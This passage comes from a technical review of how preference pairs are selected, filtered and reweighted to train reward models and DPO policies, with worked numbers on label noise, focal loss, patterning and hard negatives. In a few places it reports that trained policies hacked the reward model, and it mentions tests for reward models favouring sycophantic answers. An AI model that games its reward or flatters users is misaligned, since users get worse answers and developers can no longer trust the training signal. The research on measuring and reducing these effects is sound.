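The two groups measured difficulty differently. The simplest measure is the labelled margin, which stays the same whatever model the developer trains. Lin and colleagues instead used the reward gap of a reward model that they had already trained on the dataset. Qi and colleagues used a gap computed from a policy $\pi$ trained with DPO and the model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ it started as:

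$$d_{\text{implicit}}=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

This implicit gap is positive if DPO multiplied the probability of the chosen response by more than that of the rejected one.

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the measures conflict. The prompt contains a plot summary of the film *Zulu Dawn*, asks what Zulu soldiers are called, and tells the model to reply "No answer" if the summary doesn't say. The summary doesn't say, so "No answer" was the correct response. But ArmoRM, which labelled this dataset, gave it a rescaled score of 5.0 and gave the other response, "Impis", 11.2, so "Impis" was wrongly labelled as the chosen response. The pair looks easy by its labelled margin of 6.2, but very hard by the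 gap computed from the language model's own probabilities, which was −5.5.

Huang and colleagues scored pairs before DPO began, when the implicit gap is zero for every pair, so they replaced the gap with the difference in log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant.

Whether a method uses the sign of the gap also matters. Suppose three pairs have gaps of −4, 0.1 and 5. Lin and colleagues ranked pairs by absolute gap, so their method would discard the 0.1 pair first and keep the −4 pair. Qi and colleagues ranked by signed gap, so their method would select the −4 pair first. Both methods can therefore keep a pair that the model confidently misranks, although Lin's is meant to find clear pairs and Qi's difficult ones.

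Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found that UltraFeedback pairs with larger labelled margins tended to have larger gaps under a Skywork reward model, but smaller representation distances between the two responses under a separate embedding model. The two Go programs that differ by one letter show how this can happen, since they are almost identical but one is plainly better.

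### Label noise

The main objection to keeping hard pairs is that many of them may be mislabelled. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and that a reward model identifies the better response 90% of the time, whether or not the label is right. The model disagrees with the label on 90 of the 900 correctly labelled pairs, where it is wrong, and on 90 of the 100 mislabelled pairs, where it is right. Half of the pairs on which it disagrees with the label are therefore mislabelled, compared with 10% of the whole dataset.

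The share of misranked pairs that have wrong labels depends heavily on the accuracy of the model that does the selecting. If the model is right 70% of the time, 21% of the pairs it misranks have wrong labels. If it is right 97% of the time, 78% do. So misranked pairs are mostly useful training examples when the selecting model is weak, but mostly labelling errors when it is strong.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* was an early attempt to find and handle labeling errors. Its researchers trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders and measured preference strength by the average reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The average was negative for roughly a quarter of the pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. The researchers considered reversing suspect labels, softening them, or dropping the pairs.

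In the example with a 90% accurate model, reversing the labels of all the misranked pairs would correct 90 errors and create 90 new ones, for no net gain. Dropping those pairs would leave 820, only 10 of them mislabelled, but it would also remove the 90 correctly labelled pairs that would have been most useful for training the model.

Softening is a compromise. It treats the label as having a probability $\alpha$ of being wrong and changes the loss to

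$$-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(d)-\alpha\log\sigma(-d)$$

This loss is lowest at a gap of $\ln((1-\alpha)/\alpha)$. With $\alpha=0.2$, training stops widening the gap at 1.39, whereas the ordinary loss would keep widening it. The pair still trains the model toward its label, so softening limits the damage from a wrong label but doesn't remove it.

Lin and colleagues checked for noise by having GPT-4 judge 512 HH-RLHF pairs 12 times each. They divided the pairs into fifths by absolute reward gap. In the fifth with the largest gaps, GPT-4 agreed with the dataset's label 83% of the time. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, it agreed less than half the time, and its 12 verdicts were unanimous on fewer than 40% of the pairs. GPT-4 has biases, but this is good evidence that HH-RLHF pairs with small gaps are often near-ties or mislabeled.

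### Keeping the clear pairs

Lin and colleagues tested their filter by training reward models on the pairs with the largest absolute gaps, keeping between 40% and 100% of the HH-RLHF pairs they had set aside for reward modelling. They then trained policies against each reward model with PPO. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's answer to the dataset's chosen response. The percentage in brackets is the share of pairs kept.

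| Policy | All pairs | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |

These are the best results over several subset sizes, so they probably overstate the gains somewhat. But the large-gap subsets beat random ones at nearly every size. The same approach worked for DPO, where keeping the 60% of pairs with the largest implicit gaps raised the win rate from 66.8% to 73.6%.

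Surprisingly, the filtered reward models were hardly any better at ranking held-out pairs. However, the average probability they gave to the chosen response rose, which suggests that their reward gaps had widened. Razin and colleagues' results may explain the better policies, since a policy learns faster when the scores of its responses vary more. If so, some of the gain came from a stronger training signal rather than a more accurate one. Lin and colleagues didn't track a gold reward during PPO, so we can't tell from their experiment whether filtering delays reward hacking. They did test the reward models for a preference for sycophantic answers, which was lower overall with filtering but fluctuated a lot with the size of the subset.

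They also offer a theoretical argument. Suppose annotators would prefer the chosen response with probability $p$. An ideal loss would count both possible labels in proportion, but the dataset records only one. The squared error in the loss for that pair is

$$(1-p)^2d^2$$

Lin and colleagues conclude that pairs with large and consistent gaps give the smallest error. However, their derivation averages $(1-p)^2$ and $d^2$ separately, as if they were independent, even though it sets $p=\sigma(d)$. Kept together, they give an error of $(1-\sigma(d))^2d^2$, which is zero at a gap of zero, highest at about 1.3, and small again at wide gaps. By this measure, near-ties are not a problem, because the loss for two responses with equal scores is 0.69 whichever one the annotator picks.

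The argument works better for gradients. Even when a pair's reward gap is already right, a single random label pushes it up or down, and the variance of that push is $p(1-p)$. Near-ties therefore add the most noise to training, since the variance is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.05 when $p$ is 0.95.

Filtering pairs by gap size raised the average gap and lowered its variance at the same time. Either change could explain the results, so the experiments don't establish that consistent gaps are better than diverse ones. Policies also got worse when the filter kept fewer than about half the pairs. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the remaining preferences being too uniform, which is a reason to keep some diversity.

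### Keeping the hardest tenth

To select pairs, Qi and colleagues computed implicit gaps with an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with DPO. They then trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest signed gaps. The table gives average RewardBench scores. SHP is a large dataset of human preferences, and RLHFlow is a set of 100,000 synthetic pairs.

| Training data | Random tenth | Hardest tenth | All pairs |
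|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 68.8 | 70.6 | 70.1 |
| Skywork | 71.9 | 75.9 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 70.2 | 73.3 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | 73.9 | 75.2 | 75.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 68.0 | 70.5 | 71.1 |

Reward models trained on the hardest tenth of the pairs beat those trained on a random tenth every time, but they beat those trained on the full dataset only on SHP. Qi and colleagues report that their method surpassed full training in over 67.5% of cases. On the first four datasets, however, the reward models did so in only 11 of 20 comparisons, counting the four categories and the average for each dataset.

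On the Skywork data, training on the hardest tenth of pairs instead of all of them raised the Chat-Hard score from 68.9 to 77.9 but lowered Reasoning from 83.5 to 61.4, a trade-off that the averages do not show. A random tenth scored 63.4 on Reasoning, so most of that loss came from having less data, and choosing hard pairs did not reduce it. Selecting by difficulty can also change the mix of subjects, which may be why it helped Chat-Hard so much more than Reasoning.

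Some of the benefit may come from length, since the selected responses were about 7% longer than average. Selecting the tenth of the Skywork pairs with the longest responses gave an average score of 73.0, about a quarter of the way from the score for a random tenth to the score for the hardest tenth.

For DPO, the hardest tenth did better relative to the full dataset. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained on the hardest tenth of the Skywork data had a length-corrected win rate of 20.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 18.1% when trained on all the pairs. But a random tenth reached 19.6%, so more than half of the gain came from using fewer pairs. On SHP and UltraFeedback, the hardest tenth and the full dataset performed about equally well.

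Narrowing the selection to the hardest 5% of SHP lowered the reward model's average RewardBench score to 62.8. That subset still had about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the 10% subset of UltraFeedback that produced a score of 73.3, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the whole problem. The hardest pairs may contain the most labeling errors.

Lin and colleagues had also tried keeping small-gap pairs first, and their reward models' accuracy fell below 50%. The result on HH-RLHF may have differed partly because Lin and colleagues' selecting model had trained on the same pairs. If a model has trained on a pair and still can't separate the responses, the pair is more likely to be a near-tie. Qi and colleagues' selecting policy hadn't trained on the pairs, so it could fail to separate the responses just because it lacked the relevant knowledge. The two groups also used different tests.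 Lin and colleagues measured accuracy on HH-RLHF's own noisy labels, whereas Qi and colleagues used RewardBench, which has cleaner labels.

On the hardest tenth of the HH-RLHF pairs, Qi and colleagues' selecting policy was probably wrong more often than the labels were. The dataset is so noisy that the policy likely ranked more than a tenth of all pairs opposite to their labels, and if so, it did this for every pair in the hardest tenth. If most of those labels had been wrong, the new reward model trained on them should have learned many preferences backwards, but it scored 70.5.

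### Two studies of DPO

Huang and colleagues combine two measures. Their metric, which they call alignment potential, is the absolute labelled margin minus the absolute implicit gap:

$$M_{AP}=|r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)|-|d_{\text{implicit}}|$$

Here $r$ is the outside judge's score. The metric is high when the judge scores the two responses clearly differently but the policy does not yet distinguish them clearly. The policy has little left to learn from a pair that both already distinguish clearly, and a pair that neither does may be a near-tie.

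The Zulu pair shows why Huang and colleagues use absolute values. Subtracting the signed gap would give $6.2-(-5.5)=11.7$, nearly seven times the dataset's average for that version of the metric, and the mislabelled pair would be among the first selected. With absolute values it scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. Using absolute values amounts to treating strong disagreement between judge and policy as a sign of a bad label, and GPT-4 agreed with the labels of the selected pairs more often when they were chosen this way. But the metric also passes over pairs where the judge is right and the policy is confidently wrong.

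Huang and colleagues selected the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000, and trained Llama and Gemma policies with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. Compared with a random 40%, their selection raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 2.5 points for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, it raised the win rate by 4.7 and 7.1 points. It also did better than selecting by either measure alone, and it still performed better with DPO or with labels from a different reward model. The two measures have different scales, so users have to choose how to weight them, and the best weight varied between datasets.

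They also prove that training on the pairs where the policy is furthest from its target takes less than half as many steps as training on random pairs. The proof assumes that each update uses the exact probability of a preference, so it leaves out label noise, the main reason to be cautious about such pairs.

Pang and colleagues chose pairs by the labelled margin alone, which is the difference between the two responses' ratings. In UltraFeedback, this margin is less than one point for about half of the pairs. They trained a Llama policy with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three margin ranges, and the win rate fell as the margins shrank. They suspect the cause is likelihood displacement, in which training makes the chosen response less likely. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on how the probability of the chosen response changes relative to that of the rejected one, so training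 can lower both.

Their alternative, MixDPO, trains on the pairs in order from the largest margin to the smallest. It uses DPO for most pairs, then switches to supervised fine-tuning for the 7,387 with the smallest margins. Fine-tuning makes the chosen response more likely and ignores the rejected one. It is much less sensitive to label noise, because imitating the wrong response does little harm when both are good and nearly tied.

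Compared with plain DPO, MixDPO raised the length-corrected win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 9.4% to 14.4%, but lowered its Arena-Hard result from 20.4% to 16.6%. The AlpacaEval improvement also depended on which pairs were used for fine-tuning. The win rate was only 3.8% when Pang and colleagues fine-tuned on about half the dataset, and 8.7% when they swapped the hardest tenth with the next hardest. It was 7.1% when they measured difficulty by the gap between a reward model's scores, although that run also used a lower learning rate.

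MixDPO has no direct equivalent for reward models. A reward model scores responses but doesn't write them, so it can't learn from a near-tie by imitating the chosen response. Likelihood displacement doesn't affect it, because lowering both scores by the same amount changes neither the loss nor the ranking. Label noise does affect reward models, since they train on the same labels as DPO. A developer could adapt the combined metric by using the reward model's own gap in place of the policy's, but Huang and colleagues tested the metric only on policies.

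### Checking the labels of hard pairs

Much of the dispute would disappear if developers knew which hard pairs had correct labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* tried to determine this for its 40 million pairs and kept 26 million of them.

In the first stage, people verified the labels of a relatively small set of pairs, with help from search engines and language models. Language models then labelled further pairs, guided by similar verified examples. The developers repeatedly looked for pairs that resembled the current reward model's mistakes, so harder pairs got more attention. In the second, automatic stage, reward models and language models checked the remaining millions of labels, and the pairs that passed went into the final dataset.

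An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 carefully curated pairs, or 1.8% of an earlier 16-million-pair version of the dataset, outperformed the best earlier reward models with 70 billion parameters. This is the strongest evidence that quality mattered more than quantity. Once the labels were clean, adding more curated pairs kept improving performance, unlike adding the 12 million uncurated pairs mentioned earlier.

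These comparisons test curation as a whole, so they don't show whether easy or hard pairs are better to train on. The automatic stage probably removed some correctly labelled hard pairs along with the mislabelled ones. But many of the discarded labels must have been wrong, because reversing them improved the final model, as described earlier. The earlier calculation predicts this result when the selecting model is accurate.

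An automatic check can only catch errors that the checking models don't share. If a label favours a padded answer and the checking models also score padding too highly, the pair passes the check.

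## Reweighting the pairs

A developer can keep all the pairs and change how much each one counts, instead of discarding some. Multiplying a pair's loss by 2 has the same effect on the average gradient as including the pair twice, and multiplying it by 0 removes the pair. NormBT sets these weights from the representation distance. Other methods set them from the model's own predictions, the labelled margin, the source of the pair, or the pair's measured effect on a benchmark.

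### Focal loss

Computer-vision researchers introduced focal loss in 2017 for object detection. A detector examines a huge number of locations in each image, and nearly all of them are background. It soon learns to classify each background location with high confidence, but there are so many that their small losses add up. Focal loss multiplies each loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the right answer and $\gamma$ is a setting, often 2. Suppose an image has 10,000 background locations with $p=0.99$ and 10 objects with $p=0.3$. With $\gamma=2$, the background makes up 89% of the ordinary loss but only 0.2% of the focal loss.

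InternLM2's developers had up to 2.4 million preference pairs and wanted to avoid overfitting to the many easy ones. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* gives their focal ranking loss as

$$-\Big(1-2\max\big(0,\;P-\tfrac12\big)\Big)^{\gamma}\log P,\qquad P=\sigma(d)$$

with $\gamma=2$. The weight in front of the logarithm is 0.01 when the model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.95, 0.25 at 0.75 and 0.81 at 0.55. It is 1 for every misranked pair. The original focal factor would also reduce the weight of misranked pairs, for example to 0.30 at a probability of 0.45.

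Late in training, this shifts the balance strongly toward the hard pairs. In the earlier example of 9,000 easy pairs and 1,000 hard ones, the hard pairs made up 19% of the total update with the plain loss, 54% with NormBT, and about 90% with the focal ranking loss. But at the start of training, every gap is near zero and every weight is near 1, so the easy pairs still have most of the influence on what the model learns first.

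The formula also has a side effect on near-ties because the weight itself depends on the reward gap. If the optimiser differentiates the whole formula, the push to widen the gap jumps from 0.50 to 1.19 as a pair goes from just misranked to just correctly ranked. When raters split evenly on a pair, the plain loss is lowest at a gap of zero, but the focal ranking loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.44 in either direction, so it trains the model to score one response higher. On clear pairs, the focal loss favours a smaller gap than the plain loss does. If 90% of raters agree, its lowest point is at a gap of about 1.4, compared with 2.2 for the plain loss. This restrains the growth of scores, which the developers limited further with a penalty that keeps every score between −5 and 5.

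No published ablation isolates the focal term in InternLM2. The developers' ablation of the reward model tests a different feature, its separate system prompts for different subjects. They also trained policies against the reward model with PPO. The 20-billion-parameter policy's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 8.0% to 21.8%, while its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 48.7 to 42.2. Without a matching run on the plain loss, we can learn little about focal weighting from either change. The policies still hacked the reward, and the developers added new pairs between rounds to correct this.

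*Skywork-Reward* comes closest to a controlled test. It tried focal loss and several other losses on its own data and reports that the plain Bradley-Terry loss consistently did best. That data had already been heavily filtered, so it may have contained fewer redundant easy pairs than InternLM2's. The paper also compared the losses by RewardBench accuracy, not by training policies with the resulting reward models.

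*FocalPO* (2025) reverses the idea for DPO. It multiplies the loss by $p^\gamma$, which removes most of the weight from badly misranked pairs and little from pairs that the policy ranks correctly. This makes sense if many misranked pairs have wrong labels. Unless the optimiser treats the factor as a constant, the exponent must be small, because the loss starts to fall as the ranking gets worse once $p$ is low enough. With an exponent of 2, this happens below $p=0.61$, where $-p^2\log p$ is highest. With an exponent of 0.1, it happens only below about 0.00005. Because FocalPO is a form of DPO, it trains a policy, and its results don't show how a reward model trained with the same weights would behave.

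### Margins from the labels

Focal loss ignores how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response. Meta used that information in Llama 2 by subtracting a labelled margin $m$ inside the sigmoid, with larger margins for stronger preferences. A later variant, which Xie and colleagues attribute to Wang and colleagues' work on HelpSteer2, multiplies the loss by the margin instead:

$$\text{Llama 2: } -\log\sigma(d-m)\qquad\qquad \text{scaled: } -m\log\sigma(d)$$

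The first version pushes strongly until the gap exceeds $m$. The second rewards the same thing as the plain loss but pushes harder. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes to widen the gap of a pair with a margin of 3, before accounting for representation distance.

| Current reward gap | Plain loss | Margin inside | Loss scaled by margin | Focal ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 | 0.95 |
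| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 1.13 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.0013 |

Putting the margin inside the sigmoid barely changes the push on a badly misranked pair, because that push is already close to its maximum of 1. Most of the extra push goes to correctly ranked pairs with a strong preference, which focal loss down-weights. At a gap of 3, the push with the margin is more than ten times that of the plain loss and about 400 times that of focal loss.

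Tripling a pair's loss triples its gradient, whatever the gap between the two responses' scores. In absolute terms, the gradient increases most for pairs with a strong preference that the model misranks. These may be the most useful pairs in the dataset, since a strong preference suggests that the label is right. Meta's helpfulness results suggest that such pairs can also be common.

Both losses can still work against focal weighting because strongly preferred pairs tend to be easier. In the example with 9,000 easy pairs, suppose every pair has a margin of 3. Putting the margin inside the sigmoid reduces the hard pairs' share of the total update from 19% to 4%, while scaling leaves it at 19%. If the hard pairs had a margin of only 1, scaling would reduce their share to 7%. Neither loss removes the effect of representation distance. Xie and colleagues explain that both change only the prediction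 error, so two programs that differ by one letter still produce a small update.

Miao and colleagues combine the two ideas in AdaJudge, multiplying a focal factor by the square root of the preference strength. If strengths run from 1 to 3 and the focal exponent is 2, an easy pair with the strongest preference and a probability of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.004, while a pair with the weakest preference and a probability of 0.55 gets 0.20. The square root keeps the preference strength from overriding the focal factor, but the loss then puts most of its weight on the pairs with the least reliable labels. Their experiments examine how AdaJudge condenses a response into a score, and don't isolate the loss's effect or test it by training a policy.

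Meta trained the Llama 2 chat models using reward models that included its margin, but it also made many other changes. In Xie and colleagues' best-of-N test, which didn't train a policy, NormBT beat both margin losses, among other variants.

### Balanced sampling

A developer can also reweight a dataset by sampling it unevenly. If one source supplies 10,000 pairs and another 1,000, taking 1,000 from each has the same average effect as giving the larger source a weight of 0.1. Training on the smaller sample takes less compute but leaves 9,000 of the pairs unused.

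Li and colleagues balanced ToolRM's training data by source and by preference strength. After they split conversations into separate steps, the largest source had 59,960 examples and the smallest 1,724, a ratio of about 35 to 1. Their labelling rule made weak preferences fairly trustworthy, because a response with one wrong argument is worse than one with none, even if the two look almost the same. But in a dataset of human comparisons, the same balancing would increase the share of near-ties.

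The procedure also favoured complex tasks, measuring complexity by the number of tool calls and arguments in the reference answer. In an ablation, replacing the procedure with random sampling lowered accuracy on the paper's tool-use benchmark from 71.9% to 67.2%, but it also lowered average complexity from 5.83 to 4.43. The ablation therefore doesn't show whether the drop in complexity caused the 4.6-point loss. The untrained model scored 57.6%, so training with random sampling provided about two-thirds of the total improvement.

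Another result suggests task complexity matters. The same procedure gave higher accuracy with 30,000 pairs than with 40,000, which Li and colleagues attribute to the simpler tasks the larger sample had to include. If they are right, some of the benefit they credit to balance comes from complexity.

Li and colleagues used ToolRM, a generative judge, to choose among sampled tool calls and to write criticism that another model used to correct its answers. Choosing the best of 16 responses with ToolRM gave accuracy 3.2 points higher than a single response, and 1.3 points higher than choosing with the untrained judge. Because these experiments improved the output of a fixed model and didn't train a policy against the judge, they provide little evidence about reward hacking.

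### Patterning

The methods so far rely on a guess about which pairs matter, such as hard pairs or those with a strong preference. Patterning estimates each pair's effect directly. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet apply it to the style-sensitive 9-billion-parameter Gemma reward model described earlier, using its 74,508 training pairs. They aimed to raise the model's accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons.

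They first train the reward model normally. Then they create many slightly altered copies by training it further with random noise added to the steps, while pulling the weights back towards the trained model. For each copy, they record the loss on every training pair and on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits of RM-Bench.

If copies with a lower loss on a certain training pair also tend to have a lower loss on Hard, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. The paper calls this predicted effect the pair's susceptibility. For benchmark split $i$ and training pair $j$, it is

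$$\chi_{ij}=-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\phi_i,\;\ell_j-\bar\ell\,\big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the loss on the split, $\ell_j$ is the loss on the pair, and $\bar\ell$ is the average training loss. The covariance is taken over the altered copies. With three splits, the result is a matrix with three rows and 74,508 columns.

The matrix predicts how a change in the weights will affect the benchmark losses. Patterning works backwards from the desired changes to the weights. The main target was (2, −1, −2), which asks for a higher loss on Easy, a slightly lower one on Normal and a lower one on Hard. Countless sets of weights could meet three requirements with 74,508 adjustable numbers, so the method picks the smallest change, measured by the sum of squares. The weight of pair $j$ is

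$$\rho_j = 1+\alpha\,(\chi^{+}t)_j$$

where $t$ is the target, $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse that finds the smallest change, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. For a small example, take one split and three pairs with susceptibilities of −2, 2 and 0. To lower the loss on the split by 1, the smallest change is +0.25, −0.25 and 0. With $\alpha=1$, the weights become 1.25, 0.75 and 1.

Finally, they train a new reward model from scratch with these weights. For this target, 5.3% of the weights are negative. For those pairs, the researchers swap the chosen and rejected responses and use the weight's absolute value. This only roughly approximates a negative weight, because swapping makes the gradient $e^{d}$ times as large, or about 20 times at a gap of 3.

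### What patterning changed

The table gives changes from ordinary training, in percentage points. The first three rows are averages over five runs, and the last comes from a single run.

| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three targets | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Three targets, short-refusal pairs restored | −10.9 | +0.1 | +14.6 | +1.3 | −1.4 |
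| Fifteen targets | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 | −4.3 |
| Length only | −41.3 | −3.3 | +30.0 | −4.9 | −9.4 |

The three-target version raised Hard accuracy by about as much as it lowered Easy accuracy. The target was meant to produce this shift, which is reasonable if the model's Easy accuracy came partly from rewarding style. However, the gain was very uneven, with Hard accuracy rising by 36.0 points on chat, 13.7 on mathematics and 0.3 on code. Because RM-Bench weights its subjects equally, nearly two-thirds of the overall gain in Hard accuracy came from only 129 chat prompts.

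On those prompts, the model ended up almost neutral between styles, scoring 65.5% on Easy and 65.9% on Hard. But it scored 74.3% when the styles matched, so a style difference in either direction still made it less accurate. On code, it stayed close to chance even when the styles matched, which suggests that reweighting these pairs couldn't teach it to find bugs.

The worst side effect was on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, where the correct response is to help. Easy accuracy there fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers suspected that the cause was training pairs in which a full answer beats a short refusal. They found 2,112 pairs whose rejected response was a refusal and whose chosen response was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27% had their labels swapped. Nearly all came from WildGuardMix's harmless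 prompts. Because helpful answers tend to be longer than refusals, the weights were therefore weakening the training signal for helpfulness and sometimes training the model to prefer the refusal.

To test this explanation, the researchers reset those 2,112 weights to 1 and retrained. The drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on Hard remained. This is strong evidence that the low weights caused most of the damage. Length accounted for about 60% of the reduction in these weights, since other pairs with a similar difference in length also had low weights, averaging 0.56.

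The fifteen-target version sets a separate target for each of the three splits in each of five areas, two of which are harmful and harmless safety prompts. It almost eliminated the problem with harmless prompts, where Easy accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. But it swapped the labels of 18.1% of the pairs. A curated dataset is very unlikely to have had that many wrong labels, and training on reversed labels may help explain the larger loss on RewardBench 2.

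Patterning does more than penalise length. The correlation between a pair's weight and how much longer the chosen response was than the rejected one was only −0.23 for the three-target version and close to zero for the fifteen-target one. When the researchers set weights by length alone, the model overcorrected and became more accurate on Hard than on Easy. They hadn't tuned the strength of this penalty, though, so a gentler one might compete with patterning.

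The weights carried over well to other Gemma models without new measurements. Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points in a model with 2 billion parameters and by 13.6 in one with 27 billion. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it rose by 2.8 points with a standard error of 1.6, which could be chance. The transfer matters because measuring the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 processors. The paper compares its results with SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a finished reward model and needs no retraining. SteerRM's main version gained up to 10.3 points on Hard, on a different model, while losing only 5.5 on Easy.

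The main weakness of the evidence is that the researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure success. The model doesn't train on RM-Bench's responses, but the weights contain information about which of them are correct, so a gain on those same 1,327 prompts is weaker evidence than a gain on new ones. Accuracy fell on RewardBench 2, which is a more independent check, though not fully independent because the researchers consulted it when they chose the target and its strength. A gentler target in the same paper raised the Hard score by 9.2 points and left the RewardBench 2 score about the same.

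The theory behind the weights also holds only for small changes, and these were large. The paper acknowledges this and treats the theory as a guide to the direction of the change. It didn't train a policy on any of the reweighted models. It suggests replacing the benchmark losses with measurements of a policy's behaviour, which would target reward hacking more directly.

### When weights stop mattering

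All of these methods assume that a pair with more weight has more influence on the finished model. Research on importance weighting, which means giving some training examples more weight than others, finds that the effect of the weights can fade once a network fits all its training data.

The Bradley-Terry loss shows why. Suppose the model can adjust the reward gap of each pair independently. If a pair has a weight of $w$, the earlier formula for how its gap grows over training time $t$ becomes

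$$e^{d}+d-1=wt$$

At $t=1$, a pair with a weight of 1 has a gap of 0.44 and a pair with a weight of 10 has a gap of 2.18, about five times as wide. At $t=1{,}000$, the gaps are 6.9 and 9.2, so the heavier pair's gap is only a third wider. The model ranks both pairs correctly, and the weight has mostly determined which one it learned first.

Weights have a lasting effect when pairs conflict. In the earlier example, where the model uses only length, the longer response wins 60% of the pairs and the best length bonus is 0.41. Giving the other 40% a weight of 1.5 makes the two groups count equally, and the best bonus becomes zero however long training lasts. A large network trained for many passes may avoid this conflict by memorising details specific to each pair. Once it ranks every pair correctly, the weights have little further effect.

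Reward models usually stop training well before then. InternLM2's reward models and those in *Patterning in Practice* each trained for one pass over the data, so they saw each pair only once and couldn't have memorised it beforehand. The large effects of patterning also show directly that weights can matter in such short training. The concern is more serious for developers who make several passes over a small dataset, particularly if most of its pairs are easy to fit.

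It can also apply within a single pass when many pairs share a cue. Giving 9,000 such pairs a weight of 0.1 leaves them with the influence of 900. That may still be enough to teach the cue, since Zhang and colleagues' reward model learned to favour lists from about 100 pairs at most. Lower weights make the model learn such a cue later, but they don't train the model against it.

Large weights add noise even when they work, because most of the random error from the labels then comes from a few pairs. Suppose a developer gives 1,000 of 10,000 pairs a weight of 10 and leaves the rest at 1. By the standard formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, the weighted average is about as noisy as an ordinary average over 3,300 pairs.

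Positive weights also can't add a comparison that the dataset lacks. Suppose that whenever only one of the two responses contains a list, that response wins. Positive weights can't create a pair in which it loses. Patterning can create one by swapping a label, but the new label may be wrong.

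## Training on hard negatives

When a dataset lacks a comparison that the reward model needs, such as a fluent wrong answer against a plain right one, a developer has to create it. Several methods do this with hard negatives, which are rejected responses that the current reward model scores too highly.

### The mining loop

Most of these methods follow the same loop. The developer finds responses that the reward model overrates, confirms that each is worse than another response to the same prompt, adds the pairs to the training data and retrains the model. The developer then repeats the search, because the new model will have different errors.

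Suppose a prompt asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Everest. One response answers about 70°C, and the reward model scores it 1.2. Another answers 100°C, explains at length that water's boiling point never changes, and scores 2.0. The developer looks up the answer and stores the pair with the first response as chosen, so the reward gap is −0.8. This pair moves the weights about 125 times as much as it would if the rejected response were off-topic and scored −4, assuming the model is equally sensitive to both pairs. After retraining on this pair and others like it, the right answer might score 1.6 and the wrong one 0.6, which gives the right answer a 0.73 probability of being preferred.

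This would count as only one more correct pair on a benchmark. But for a policy fully optimised with $\beta=0.1$, the old scores would multiply the odds of the wrong answer over the right one by about 3,000, while the new scores would divide them by about 22,000.

### Changing one decisive detail

A developer can make a hard negative by corrupting one part of a good answer, such as a fact or a proof step, and leaving the rest unchanged. RM-Bench's chat pairs use this method to test reward models, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train them.

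The CROME method first asks a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which attributes should determine the quality of an answer to a given question. These attributes, typically including factual accuracy and relevance, form the causal rubric. Gemini then rewrites a good answer to make it worse on one attribute, or a weaker answer to make it better on one, changing as little else as possible. Each rewrite is paired with its original, and the version that is better on the chosen attribute is treated as the preferred answer.

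Rewriting rarely changes only one thing, since a clearer answer may also be longer. CROME therefore takes pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. The loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(d)+\log\sigma(-d)\big]$$

which is lowest at a gap of zero. RRM also uses ties between irrelevant answers, but it has no rewritten ones. Finally, CROME keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model misranks or is unsure about.

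The table gives RewardBench scores for standard Bradley-Terry reward models trained on UltraFeedback.

| Base model and method | Average | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B, ordinary | 79.1 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Gemma 9B, RRM | 83.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
| Gemma 9B, CROME | 85.5 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |
| Qwen 7B, ordinary | 72.7 | 46.3 | 68.0 | 79.4 |
| Qwen 7B, RRM | 78.2 | 59.7 | 72.4 | 82.7 |
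| Qwen 7B, CROME | 80.8 | 58.7 | 78.9 | 88.7 |

CROME's lead over RRM comes mostly from Safety. On Chat-Hard, it falls slightly behind RRM with both of these base models, though it leads with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The shortfall is surprising for a method trained on fine distinctions.

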